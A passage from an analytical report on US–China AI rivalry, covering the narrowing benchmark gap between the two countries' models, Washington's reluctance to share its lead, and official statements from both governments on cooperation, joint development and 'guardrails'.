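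The American government has also not become visibly more willing to share as its lead has shrunk. China Daily's *US urged to collaborate more in the field of AI* (2026) cites a Bloomberg analyst's estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3% on benchmark scores after a DeepSeek release in September, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. A smaller lead should make pooling more attractive, but Washington responded by trying to protect the lead. We would expect this from a government that thinks the risk from racing is low, or that cares mostly about who wins. Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins".

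### Whether anyone has proposed joint development

Neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed that they develop advanced AI together. According to China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump wanted more cooperation in "farm products, energy, super intelligence and other fields", but the account gives no details. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had already said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A joint laboratory would give a foreign government far more influence over American AI than a dialogue would, even if it did not govern anyone else's AI.

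China's statements leave more room for joint development. In Washington, Xi said that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). That could mean anything from buying American chips to running a joint laboratory, but Xi went on to suggest only continued dialogue, an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and joint efforts to prevent misuse. A few days later, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called on the two countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes" instead of engaging in an arms race. This wording suggests mutual limits, but China has not said publicly what limits it would accept on its own models.
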